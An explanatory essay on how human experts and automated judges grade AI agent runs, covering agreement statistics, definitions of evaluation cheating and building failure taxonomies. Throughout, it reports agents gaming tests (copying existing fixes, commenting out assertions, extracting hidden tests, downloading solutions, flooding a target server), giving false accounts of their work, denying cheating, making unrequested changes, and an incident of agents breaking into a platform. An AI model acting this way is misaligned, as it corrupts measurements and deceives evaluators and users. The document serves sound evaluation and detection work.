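# Human experts and automated judges in the evaluation of AI agents

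## Agents, trajectories and the two kinds of grader

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another) to complete a task. On each pass, the model reads what has happened so far, chooses an action and receives the result. It repeats this until it reports that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or cost. Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an agent takes actions such as editing files, running programs and issuing refunds. Developers and public institutes test agents on realistic tasks and grade what they did, and the grades inform decisions about which model to release and how to train the next one.

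Graders assess the trajectory, the ordered record of the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and any visible reasoning in one agent run. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) calls these records logs, while other papers use "transcript" or "trace". *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking the critiques that language models write about agent runs, uses "trajectory" and calls a single step a span. Other language models now do most of the grading. Such a grader is usually called an LLM-as-a-judge. "Autograder", "monitor" and "scanner" mean much the same, and "automated judge" covers them all.

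### One run, start to finish

In an invented example, a programmer asks a coding agent to find and fix a bug that makes a billing program charge sales tax twice on some refunds, and tells it to leave the test files alone. The agent runs the project's 42 tests, and one fails. It opens the file that computes refunds, edits a line and reruns the tests, with the same result. It installs a newer version of a currency library, which changes nothing. Then it searches the version history, the archive of every change to the project, and finds an abandoned branch where another developer had already fixed the bug. The agent copies that fix across, and all 42 tests pass. In its closing message, the agent says it traced the double charge to a rounding step and corrected it. Afterwards the evaluation's script reruns the tests and records that all 42 pass.

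The grader has an instruction, a series of tool calls, their outputs, a final claim and a test result, and these do not all support the same verdict. The bug is gone, but the agent's account of the work is false, and the newer library is still installed though nobody asked for it. Whether copying the old repair was fair depends on the purpose of the task. A company that wants its refunds fixed will be satisfied, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can debug has learned very little. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes similar behaviour in internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left over from earlier attempts.

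### Three ways to grade it

A programmed check of the outcome runs the tests, compares a database with its expected contents, or inspects the files the agent left behind. It is cheap to run, repeatable, and does not rely on the agent's account of what it did. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the billing case, the check returns only a pass.

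A programmed check can miss what an agent did on the way to its result. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, notes that a run's path can matter over hundreds of steps, while the standard check looks only at the final state. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for side effects that ordinary success tests ignore. Anthropic's Claude Code missed the objective in 1% of its code-writing runs, but made unnecessary changes to the computing environment in almost 10%, by an automated judge's count. Programs can also search the tool calls for side effects, but only for patterns that somebody wrote down beforehand. A programmed check can also be too strict. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, a grader rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model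 a less restrictive set-up, the model's score rose from 42% to 95%.

An automated judge reads all or part of the trajectory and applies a rubric, which is the set of written criteria, definitions and examples that a person or a judge uses to grade a run. A rubric for the billing task might require the grader to check whether the agent changed anything beyond the refund code and whether its closing message matches its steps. A judge can catch the false claim because the text contains both the claim and the steps that contradict it.

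Whether an automated judge detects an agent's faults depends on which text it gets. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk, so that every faulty run had a clean counterpart. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. In one example, the agent refunded the right amount but skipped the required eligibility check. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged the runs with unchanged replies exactly as often as their clean counterparts, so it could not distinguish them. The same model, when shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all of these faulty runs and none of the 100 clean runs.

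Even a full trajectory may not record the present state of a file, a database or a live web page. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing class of judges that use tools to fetch such evidence before they decide. Tools cannot supply grading decisions that nobody has made. If the rubric does not cover old branches in the version history, for example, the judge must guess how to treat them.

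The third grader is an expert who reads the run and knows the task's domain or how agents tend to behave. An expert can bring in facts from outside the record (for instance, that the newer currency library breaks the payroll program) and can ask what the task was meant to measure. Experts are also slow, expensive and inconsistent. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two people independently label 120 customer-service runs with the company policy in front of them. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the policy, and 74% of the time after a meeting to align their criteria.

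One person's reading is therefore a weak reference. The expert label is the final human verdict on a trajectory or step, after the annotators settle any disagreement. Im's two annotators settled theirs in a meeting and recorded a justification for each result, while Do and colleagues took the majority verdict of three annotators. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three specialists in tool-using agents each labelled 100 runs without knowing the judge's verdicts. They had the same instructions and evidence as the judge, so that differences in information could not explain any disagreement with it.

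### Why judges took over most of the reading

Dubois and colleagues trace the interest in automated analysis to agent runs becoming longer and more numerous. Their guide brings together researchers from the UK and US government AI-testing institutes, the evaluator METR and several other groups. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, had 800 trajectories to label. Labelling them by hand in the depth required was prohibitively expensive, so the study used an automated judge that could run code and open the project's files.

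METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much material graders can face. The investigators had about 1,300 trajectories from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is around 750,000 words, or fifty hours of reading at 250 words a minute. The investigators handed most of the analysis to AI agents and were unhappy with the result, because the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the investigators did not have enough time, and according to METR, a comparable investigation would have been completely infeasible without the agents.

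### What people still do

The billing run requires human judgment at several points. Someone has to define legitimate tool use, meaning the actions that the evaluation's designers accept as a fair way to do the task. If reading the version history isn't allowed, copying the old repair is cheating. Cheating here means that the agent reached the goal by an action that is out of scope, is forbidden, or defeats what the task is meant to measure, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

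People are also needed to find failures that nobody has listed. If the designers never imagined an agent leaving upgraded libraries behind, no test or rubric line will check for it until a person notices it while reading a run. Once that person describes the pattern well enough for others to recognise it in new runs, it becomes a failure mode that a judge can search for. Difficult trajectories need people too, because competent readers disagree about them and have to argue before settling on a label. Anyone building a judge also needs expert labels to develop it, test it and correct its scores. Dubois and colleagues stress that the labelled sample should include runs the judge did not flag, since otherwise nobody finds out what it missed.

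### Scoring the judge

A two-by-two table can compare experts' labels with a judge's verdicts on the same runs. Suppose both have graded 1,000 runs for cheating. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Expert label: cheating | Expert label: no cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 10 (true positives) | 5 (false positives) |
| Judge does not flag it | 40 (false negatives) | 945 (true negatives) |

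Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the judge flags, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Specificity is the share of true non-cases that the judge does not flag, here 945 of 950, or 99.5%. Some studies count success rather than failure as the positive class, which swaps the two numbers.

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which the judge and the experts give the same answer. Here it is 955 of 1,000, or 95.5%, even though the judge missed four in five cheating runs. Raw agreement counts every run equally, and nearly all the runs are ordinary ones on which agreement is easy, so the few cheating runs barely affect the total. A judge that never flagged anything would score 95%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers judges of transaction agents in live service, makes the important distinction between whether a judge ranks outputs as a person would and what it misses.

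Cohen's kappa tries to remove the easy agreement. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance. To picture $P_e$, imagine each grader tossing a coin weighted to match how often that grader flags a run. In the table the judge flags 1.5% of runs and the experts 5%, so the coins would agree about 93.7% of the time ($0.015 \times 0.05 + 0.985 \times 0.95$), and kappa comes to about 0.29. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide written for medical research, gives the reading: 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The correction bites on people too. The 74% agreement between Im's two annotators amounts to a kappa of only 0.306, because both called most runs compliant.

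Kappa can also mislead when almost every run falls in one class, because expected agreement is then close to 1 and a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. When Do and colleagues tested judges on environment changes and excessive resource use, the judges' kappas against human labels were around zero despite high raw agreement. The same happens when failure is the common outcome. In *AdversaBench* (2026), pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of cases, but their kappas were slightly below zero because they failed nearly everything. A kappa near zero on a rare failure may mean that the judge can't detect it, or that there are too few cases to tell.

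For this reason Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer to build on sensitivity and specificity, which do not shift with the proportion of failures in the sample. Both are needed, because a judge can catch most faulty runs and still raise mostly false alarms. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 61% of all faulty runs but also 33% of clean ones, so if 5% of real traffic were faulty, only about 9% of its flags would be right. *AgentHorizon* (2026) points out that rejecting good runs understates what agents can do and throws away useful training examples, while accepting bad runs overstates what agents can do and lets bad examples into the training data.

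A grader can be consistent without being accurate. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reserves "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement with a gold standard. Im's main judge gave the same answer 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same run, but it matched the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2% of runs.

### A permanent job or a stage?

There is a serious case that the human role in grading is temporary. The best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reached 90.9% accuracy, and the success rates it gave 24 agents closely tracked those from human grading. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, found substantial agreement between its judge and human annotators on 128 runs. Under Anthropic's guide, judges need close calibration against experts at the start, but occasional human review is enough once the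 system is robust. Human graders are also an imperfect standard, as Im's annotators show.

However, better models have not always been better judges. Larger judges did not raise kappa in *iOSWorld*. In Im's study, the strongest judge let through 6 of 11 forbidden database changes, while a small one let through 10. When the strongest judge was also given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered entirely correct.

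Whether a judge can reproduce expert labels is an empirical question, and the answer may change with each new model. Deciding what the labels should reward is harder to hand over, because a judge's accuracy can't be measured until someone has set the standard. A capable model might well propose a sensible rule about old branches in the version history, but somebody would still have to decide whether to adopt it. It is unclear how many trajectories that person would need to read first.

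## Deciding which tool use is legitimate

A human or automated grader can't pass or fail the billing run until somebody decides whether copying the old fix was fair. Such decisions can determine the result of a whole evaluation, as METR found in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### One set of runs, three results

METR tests models on software tasks with known human completion times. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a classifier and about four hours to train a robust image model. METR uses a model's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

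METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did so more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. On one task, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

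METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the same attempts count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range that METR trusts its tasks to measure. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above it depends on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

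Dropping the disputed runs can also bias the result. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator drops those runs. The 50% figure is based on only six attempts and assumes that the model would have succeeded at the same rate on the other four without cheating, but a model may well cheat when it is stuck. If all ten attempts involve cheating, no data remain. This happened to METR on several of its most informative long tasks. Without the cheating runs, its estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (about five and a half years of 40-hour weeks).

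METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions. The measurement problem has persisted. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

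The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours come from the same runs with the same flags, and differ only in how those flags were treated. A better cheating detector would therefore not have closed the gap between them.

### Two official definitions

METR's definition combines exploiting a fault in the set-up with breaking a rule. Two government testing bodies each build mainly on one of these ideas.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating as solving a task in a way that exploits a gap between what evaluators want to measure and how they implemented the task, and so undermines the measurement. A model can cheat without breaking any stated rule. NIST's *Background* to the study explains that CAISI does not try to establish whether the model understood that a solution was unwelcome.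 Only the evaluator's intent matters, because a model that exploits loopholes scores higher without being any better at the skill being tested. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair to models that don't exploit them.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or explicitly disallowed by the rules. The action must also serve to reach the goal by a shortcut, workaround or unintended solution that the task should not permit.

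Both definitions cover an agent that breaks into the evaluation's own servers to read the answers. They could give different results where the rules don't cover an action or are badly written, and CAISI's archive has good examples. CAISI used language models to search its old trajectories for cheating, and people then checked every case in which the cheating had led to a solution.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs solved this way (lower bound) |
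|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Cybench consists of hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the competitor must find a secret string called a flag. Solutions to many of them are posted online. CAISI found that GPT-5 had downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for text in the flag's format and submitted the match. CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't do this, but its definition still counts the lookup as cheating because it bypasses the hacking skill that the challenge should measure. Under AISI's definition, the answer depends on whether the task's scope included the open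 internet, so someone must have defined that scope. AISI defines a scope and rules for each of its tasks, and it lists searching the internet for solutions as a common form of cheating.

In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair real bugs that the developers of open-source libraries have since fixed. CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install the packages they needed. OpenAI's o3 used that access to fetch the latest version of a library and read how someone else had solved the problem. Installing packages was legitimate, but using the same tools to look up the solution was cheating, so a list of permitted tools can't separate the two unless it also covers purposes. Claude Opus 4's runs were borderline. It looked through the version history and saw some later changes to the project, but never the official fix for the bug it was working on, and CAISI did not count those runs as solved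 by cheating.

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, disabled the checks. In one task, an assertion, which is a line of code that stops the program when a condition is false, was failing when it should not have. o4-mini turned the line into a comment so that it no longer ran. The model passed five tasks by disabling checks in this way or by adding logic that suited only the tests. Those five passes make up 0.2% of runs across the five models that CAISI compared on 498 tasks each. They make up 1% of o4-mini's runs, which could change the order of two closely matched models.

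The 4.8% comes from CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a known software vulnerability to cause a particular effect on a target server, such as making it unresponsive. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the run passed because the scoring program checked only for the effect. This run could be classified differently under the two definitions. The server was the agent's assigned target, and CAISI's prompt at the time did not require the agent to use the named vulnerability, so flooding the server was in scope and allowed on a literal reading of AISI's definition. It was cheating under CAISI's definition because the run provided no evidence that the model could exploit the vulnerability. The rate also depends heavily on the tasks, since CAISI had only 15 and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them.

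A rule can also be too broad. The same prompt restricted agents to the information and files that CAISI supplied, so an agent that downloaded the target's source code to study it would have broken the rule. CAISI considered this reasonable because human vulnerability researchers often do the same, and its definition treats the download as fair. Under AISI's definition, the download counts as explicitly disallowed, and an evaluator would have to argue that it is not the kind of shortcut the task should exclude.

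CAISI's definition suits deciding whether a score is valid. AISI's is closer to what a customer would want to know, which is whether the agent stays within the limits it was given. CAISI treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of instructions as a separate and important issue. An evaluator who publishes a cheating rate should state which definition it uses.

### Attempts and effects

CAISI's rates cover runs in which cheating produced the solution. AISI counted attempts in its cybersecurity evaluations and found many more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The tasks and models also differ, so the figures don't show that cheating has become more common. CAISI also found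 that attempts were much more frequent than successes. For example, every model it examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess was right.

AISI counted cases of cheating with an automated judge, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the judge on a set of cheating examples that people had identified, to estimate how many cases the judge missed. Such a set can only test for the kinds of cheating that people have already noticed, which is one reason to read the rates as lower bounds, as AISI does. For its published capability results, AISI also has people review transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the scores.

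Evaluators can't rely on the agent to tell them whether its action was legitimate. The models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating when questioned, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may sometimes reflect a genuine misunderstanding. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI similarly attributes some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour towards users in part to "interpreting user instructions too permissively". The agent's written reasoning is also of limited help, since Claude Opus 4.7 produced none for the cheating action in 87% of cases. Still, if a model keeps saying that a forbidden action is allowed, the evaluator has good reason to reread the task prompt.

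In *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a rubric that separates attempts from effects. They give each suspicious behaviour a code and make two decisions about it. The behaviour is "present" if the trajectory contains enough evidence that the agent did it, and "effective" if it could plausibly have changed the score. Weakening a test is present but ineffective if the scoring program will overwrite that test, and both present and effective if the weakened test survives into scoring. Obtaining the hidden tests is a violation even if the agent never uses them, but it is effective only if the information shapes the submission.

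Applying this rubric mostly means ruling out false alarms. A simple search program flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and the language models judging them dismissed most of the flags as ordinary debugging. Kim and colleagues give the rate of confirmed attempts as 2.5% of runs in one part of the report and 3.07% in another. They say no attempts were effective because the test set-up blocked them all. This seems to conflict with the report's worked example, which its appendix describes as a confirmed effective case. The agent's patch in that run matches the official fix almost line for line.

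"Effective" in this rubric means only that the behaviour could have affected the result. CAISI's reviewers use a stricter flag, which covers only cheating that led directly to a successful solution. These distinctions affect both the score and the reporting. Suppose an agent edits a test file that the scoring program later restores, and then fixes the bug properly. Failing the run understates what the agent can do, while ignoring the edit hides conduct that the agent's users would care about. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by recording the attempt and its effect in separate columns.

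### Legitimate work marked wrong

Strict rulings can fail agents that did nothing wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks for tool-using agents. The experts read the request, the tool calls and their outputs, the changes to the environment and the final reply, and settled their disagreements by adjudication. The review took 89 hours, or just under 11 minutes a run. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official labels, or 18.5%.

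| Benchmark | How it scores runs | Labels the experts contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database comparison and checks on the reply | 11 of 112 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Language model | 12 of 89 (13.5%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of calls and simulated state | 40 of 200 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Language model | 29 of 95 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-Bench run, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights will cost. The agent correctly answers \$708, the sum of the two remaining reservations at \$402 and \$306. It also makes all five expected tool calls and leaves the database in the right state. The benchmark fails the run because the reply does not contain the string "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another run, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the conversation to a human without processing either.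 The agent wrongly passes because the check only requires the database to be unchanged. Of the 11 contradicted labels on τ²-Bench, eight were fails given to good runs and three were passes given to bad ones.

Some of the 92 cases may be disputes over what to measure rather than plain mistakes. The experts judged whether the user got what they asked for. BFCL compares the final state of a simulator with a reference, and Vaghasiya and colleagues object that it fails runs over differences in punctuation or in fields irrelevant to the task. A designer who wanted exact conformity could defend some of those failures, though nobody could defend the \$1,628 case. The audit team also presents its own rival benchmark, so it has some interest in finding fault with the existing ones.

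LiveMCPBench has no fixed rule for which tool use is legitimate. Each time someone runs the evaluation, a language model writes new criteria for each task, and a model then grades the agent's run against them. Over 23 complete reruns of the same set-up, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from the agent, which behaves differently each time, and part comes from the changing criteria.

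Some permitted tool use is wasteful, and the rules give even less guidance on it. A simple count of tool calls doesn't distinguish wasteful extra calls from useful ones. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that book taxis through a simulated Chinese ride-hailing service. An agent that checks travel times from several pickup points before booking makes more tool calls than one that guesses, but it is also more likely to respect the customer's constraints. Another agent made five searches based on wrong guesses before it used the destination it had been given.

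Han and colleagues showed people pairs of successful runs on the same task and asked which was more efficient. They used the answers to fit a score:

$$U = \text{success} \times 0.8838^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times 0.7829^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

Success is 1 or 0, and $e_{\text{tool}}$ and $e_{\text{turn}}$ are the numbers of tool calls and messages to the user beyond what human support agents typically needed for the task. Three extra tool calls reduce a perfect score to about 0.69, and three extra messages to about 0.48. On new tasks, the formula picked the run that people preferred in 90.6% of the pairs with different numbers of messages. When only the number of tool calls differed, it was right in 11 of 22 pairs, and in the other 11 people preferred the run with more calls. They were judging whether each extra call had protected the customer or wasted effort, which the number of calls does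 not indicate.

### Making the rulings and writing them down

Evaluators can make most of these decisions before grading. The first step is to state what the task measures, specifically enough to exclude something. "Coding ability" is too vague to decide the billing case. If the task measures "whether the agent can find and repair a fault without seeing an existing fix", looking up the fix is illegitimate. If it measures "whether the agent can get the company's refunds right by any means open to an employee", looking up the fix is legitimate.

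Designers next list which tools agents may and may not use, and for what purposes. CAISI based its list on what agents had used the internet for. Mostly they installed software packages, but on security challenges they also consulted documentation and looked up factors of large numbers in a public database, both of which CAISI considered legitimate. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the resulting policy, under which coding evaluations now run fully offline, while cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a set of approved websites. Designers don't have to enforce a rule against a shortcut if they can remove it, for instance by deleting later commits from the version history.

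Borderline cases tend to emerge only from actual runs. CAISI deliberately began with automated reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, and had people go through the flags. It also looked for runs on which its reviewer models disagreed, because these pointed to unclear rules. Figures from *RideWay* support looking for disagreement but also show the limit of doing so. Three language models judged whether each run had succeeded, and a person relabelled 75 of the runs without seeing their verdicts. The person agreed with 93.4% of the unanimous verdicts and 78.6% of the two-to-one verdicts. However, only 14 verdicts were split, and the person disagreed with three of them. The person also disagreed with four of the 61 unanimous verdicts, which a review of only the split verdicts would have missed.

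Each ruling then needs a written reason so that the next person can apply it to similar cases. For the billing task, an evaluator who wants to measure debugging might record the following.

| Action | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reads earlier changes on the main branch | Allowed | Developers do this to find out when a bug appeared |
| Copies a fix from another branch | Cheating, affects the score | The task measures whether the agent can find the fault itself |
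| Installs a newer library to test an idea | Allowed | This is ordinary diagnosis |
| Leaves the newer library installed | Not cheating; record as a side effect | It may harm the user but does not help to pass the tests |
| Edits a test file that the script later restores | Cheating, no effect on the score | The instructions forbid it, but the edit cannot change the result |
| Gives a false account of the repair | Record separately | It concerns honesty and does not change the test result |

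The reasons matter most when an evaluator borrows a rule from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues settled a similar question about version histories largely by date. They count reading changes from before the task's starting point as normal debugging, even if the old code resembles the official fix. Reading the later change that fixed the bug is a leak, because that change was made after the version of the repository the agent has been given. The abandoned branch in the billing task is older than the starting point, so an evaluator who copied this rule without its reason would let the agent use the branch, a shortcut that this task should exclude.

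The rulings then go into both the task prompt and the rubric. CAISI's revised CVE-Bench prompt allows agents to inspect the target's source code but not to look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability. It also warns that causing the required effect by other means, such as flooding the server, will count as a failure. For the billing task, the prompt could state that the agent may read the main branch's history but may not open other branches. The rubric would repeat this with an example of each. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes rubrics with examples of what to include and exclude, plus an "other" category for unanticipated cheating. Showing reviewers the intended solution made them more reliable at spotting unintended ones. Updating the prompts helped the agents and also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

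Finally, the evaluator should decide how to count confirmed cases of illegitimate tool use before seeing any results. CAISI suggests finding and discarding such runs by hand when they are rare, and automatically marking them as failures when they are common. METR's experience supports the advice on common cases. Discarding a few runs does little harm, but discarding most attempts at the hardest tasks leaves too few to measure performance on those tasks.

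### Would clear rules be enough?

If the prompt stated every rule clearly, an automated judge could arguably apply them all, leaving experts nothing to rule on. This argument has considerable merit, since several of CAISI's problems came from missing or badly worded rules. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model developer Poolside, likewise argues that it is hard to stop agents from cheating without sufficient instructions on what counts as cheating.

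But CAISI learned which rules it needed by reading what its agents had done, and its rule against extra information was clear but too broad. Similarly, after Poolside removed the leftover version history that agents had been searching for answers, it reviewed sample runs and found more kinds of cheating, including some that no repair to the benchmark could prevent.

Some good rules still require judgment each time someone applies them. For example, the FrogNano rubric lets an agent change what a test expects if the official fix would make the new expectation true, so the grader has to understand the fix to apply the rule. Even then, Kim and colleagues count about five borderline decisions, in which the agent may have adjusted a test to match an honest but mistaken repair. Clear rules reduce the number of decisions that experts must make run by run, largely because an expert has already made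 the decision and written it down.

The other doubt is whether experts agree with each other enough for their rulings to deserve this authority. Im's annotators often disagreed about policy compliance, which is a reason for caution. In *RideWay*, a second person relabelled 23 pairs that differed only in tool calls and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them (kappa 0.658). On 17 other pairs, which had different numbers of messages, they always agreed. They disagreed only about whether an extra tool call was useful, and even there they agreed with each other more often than the formula agreed with either of them (52.2% and 60.9%). The samples are small, and one person supplied most of the study's preference labels.

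This kind of disagreement is a reason to have more than one person rule on borderline cases and to record the losing argument along with the ruling. When people still differ after discussion, the evaluator can calculate the result under each ruling. If two models keep the same order either way, they can be compared without resolving the dispute, but the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview reversed depending on the ruling.

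## Reading trajectories to find failures nobody has listed

Somebody had to notice the billing agent's leftover library before an evaluator could judge it. Turning such an observation into a category that other people and automated judges can use takes several more steps.

### From a note to a category

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs on tasks like the billing one and chooses 40 to read. She reads them without a list of expected failures and, for each run, writes down in ordinary words what went wrong and at which step. Her notes might include "upgraded the currency library and never put it back", "started a test database and left it running", "left debugging lines in the refund file", "blames a rounding error it never looked at" and "says all tests pass, but skipped two".

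She then groups the notes into things left behind (the library, the database and the debugging lines) and false reports (the rounding error and the skipped tests). Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, give explicit rules for this step. They merge labels that refer to the same mechanism and split failures that look alike but differ in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. They keep a category only if it helps someone diagnose or repair a system. For example, an agent that keeps repeating a failed tool call may be ignoring the error message, or it may be sending valid requests to a service that has changed. The first problem calls for retry limits and the second for checks on the service's interface, so Li and colleagues code them separately.

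Each group needs a definition. For the group "things left behind", she might write, "The agent leaves the files or the machine changed in a way the task did not require." She tries this on runs she hasn't read. In one, the agent upgrades a library because the repair requires the new version, and the definition correctly excludes it. In another, the agent deletes a log file that a different program was using. The definition covers this, but "things left behind" is now a poor name, and deleting someone's data may call for a different remedy. If she splits the group, she has to recheck the runs she has already coded, because some may now belong elsewhere. She stops when new runs no longer add or change a group.

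The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out the method in 1967, under the name grounded theory, after studying how hospitals deal with dying patients. Researchers build categories from interviews or field notes, rather than starting with a theory to test, and keep comparing new material with the categories they have so far. Open coding is the first labeling of the material, and theoretical saturation is the point at which new material adds no category.

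### Which runs to read

A random sample shows what agents usually do, but CAISI warns that spot-checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest also looking for particular kinds of run, though each choice has its own bias.

| Runs to read | What they tend to reveal | How they bias the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with suspiciously few steps | Unintended shortcuts, such as a leaked answer | Cheating looks common, and slow, patient cheating escapes notice |
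| Runs close to a limit on messages or tokens | Faulty tools, badly designed tasks, loops | Hard tasks dominate, and each run takes long to read |
| Easy tasks failed by a model that solved harder ones | Broken tasks, refusals, misread instructions | The choice relies on difficulty ratings that may be wrong |
| Tasks with highly variable scores across attempts | The step at which good and bad attempts diverge, or an unstable test environment | Failures that happen every time are missing |
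| Runs with tool errors | Missing software, bad permissions, poor recovery | Failures that produce no error message are missing |

Reviewers can cover more runs by reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, but they will miss the middle of the partly read ones, where the billing agent found the old branch. Dubois and colleagues also advise oversampling rare but important categories and noting each pattern and where it occurred.

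A sample chosen in this way can't give the overall failure rate. If 50 of the 1,000 runs are unusually short successes, and the evaluator reads 20 of them and finds that eight cheated, the 40% applies only to short successes. It suggests about 20 cheating runs among those 50, or 2% of the total, but the number among the other 950 is unknown. This is one reason Dubois and colleagues do not accept exploration alone as rigorous evidence. Evaluators still need to systematically count the patterns it finds.

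### When to stop

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, a 2025 study of coding agents, applies the stopping rule in the usual way. The annotators drafted their categories from 50 randomly selected runs of one agent, OpenHands. After refining the list, they coded 150 cases without needing another category and reported saturation for their sample.

That is reassuring about common failures and much less so about rare ones. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen runs contain no example of it is

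$$(1-p)^n$$

In a sample of 150 runs, a failure that affects 5% of runs is almost certain to appear, but one that affects 1% has a 22% chance of not appearing. If agents had ten different failures that each affected 1% of runs, a reader of all 150 runs should expect to miss about two of them, even if she recognised every example she saw.

Saturation also depends on how finely the reader divides the failures. A few runs may be enough to show that agents leave things behind, but it takes many more to find every kind of thing they leave. A team that wants to know roughly where its agents go wrong can therefore stop earlier than a team that wants a specific repair for each failure. Saturation on one kind of run also doesn't carry over to another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its taxonomy on incorrect trajectories and acknowledges that these don't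 capture every problem in correct ones. A sample of only incorrect runs would leave out the billing run, which passed all its tests.

### MAST and what followed

The best-known use of grounded theory on agents is MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, where several agents divide up a task (one may write code while another checks it). Cemri et al. (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had six experts read 150 trajectories until they reached saturation. The resulting taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. They include repeating a step, failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input.

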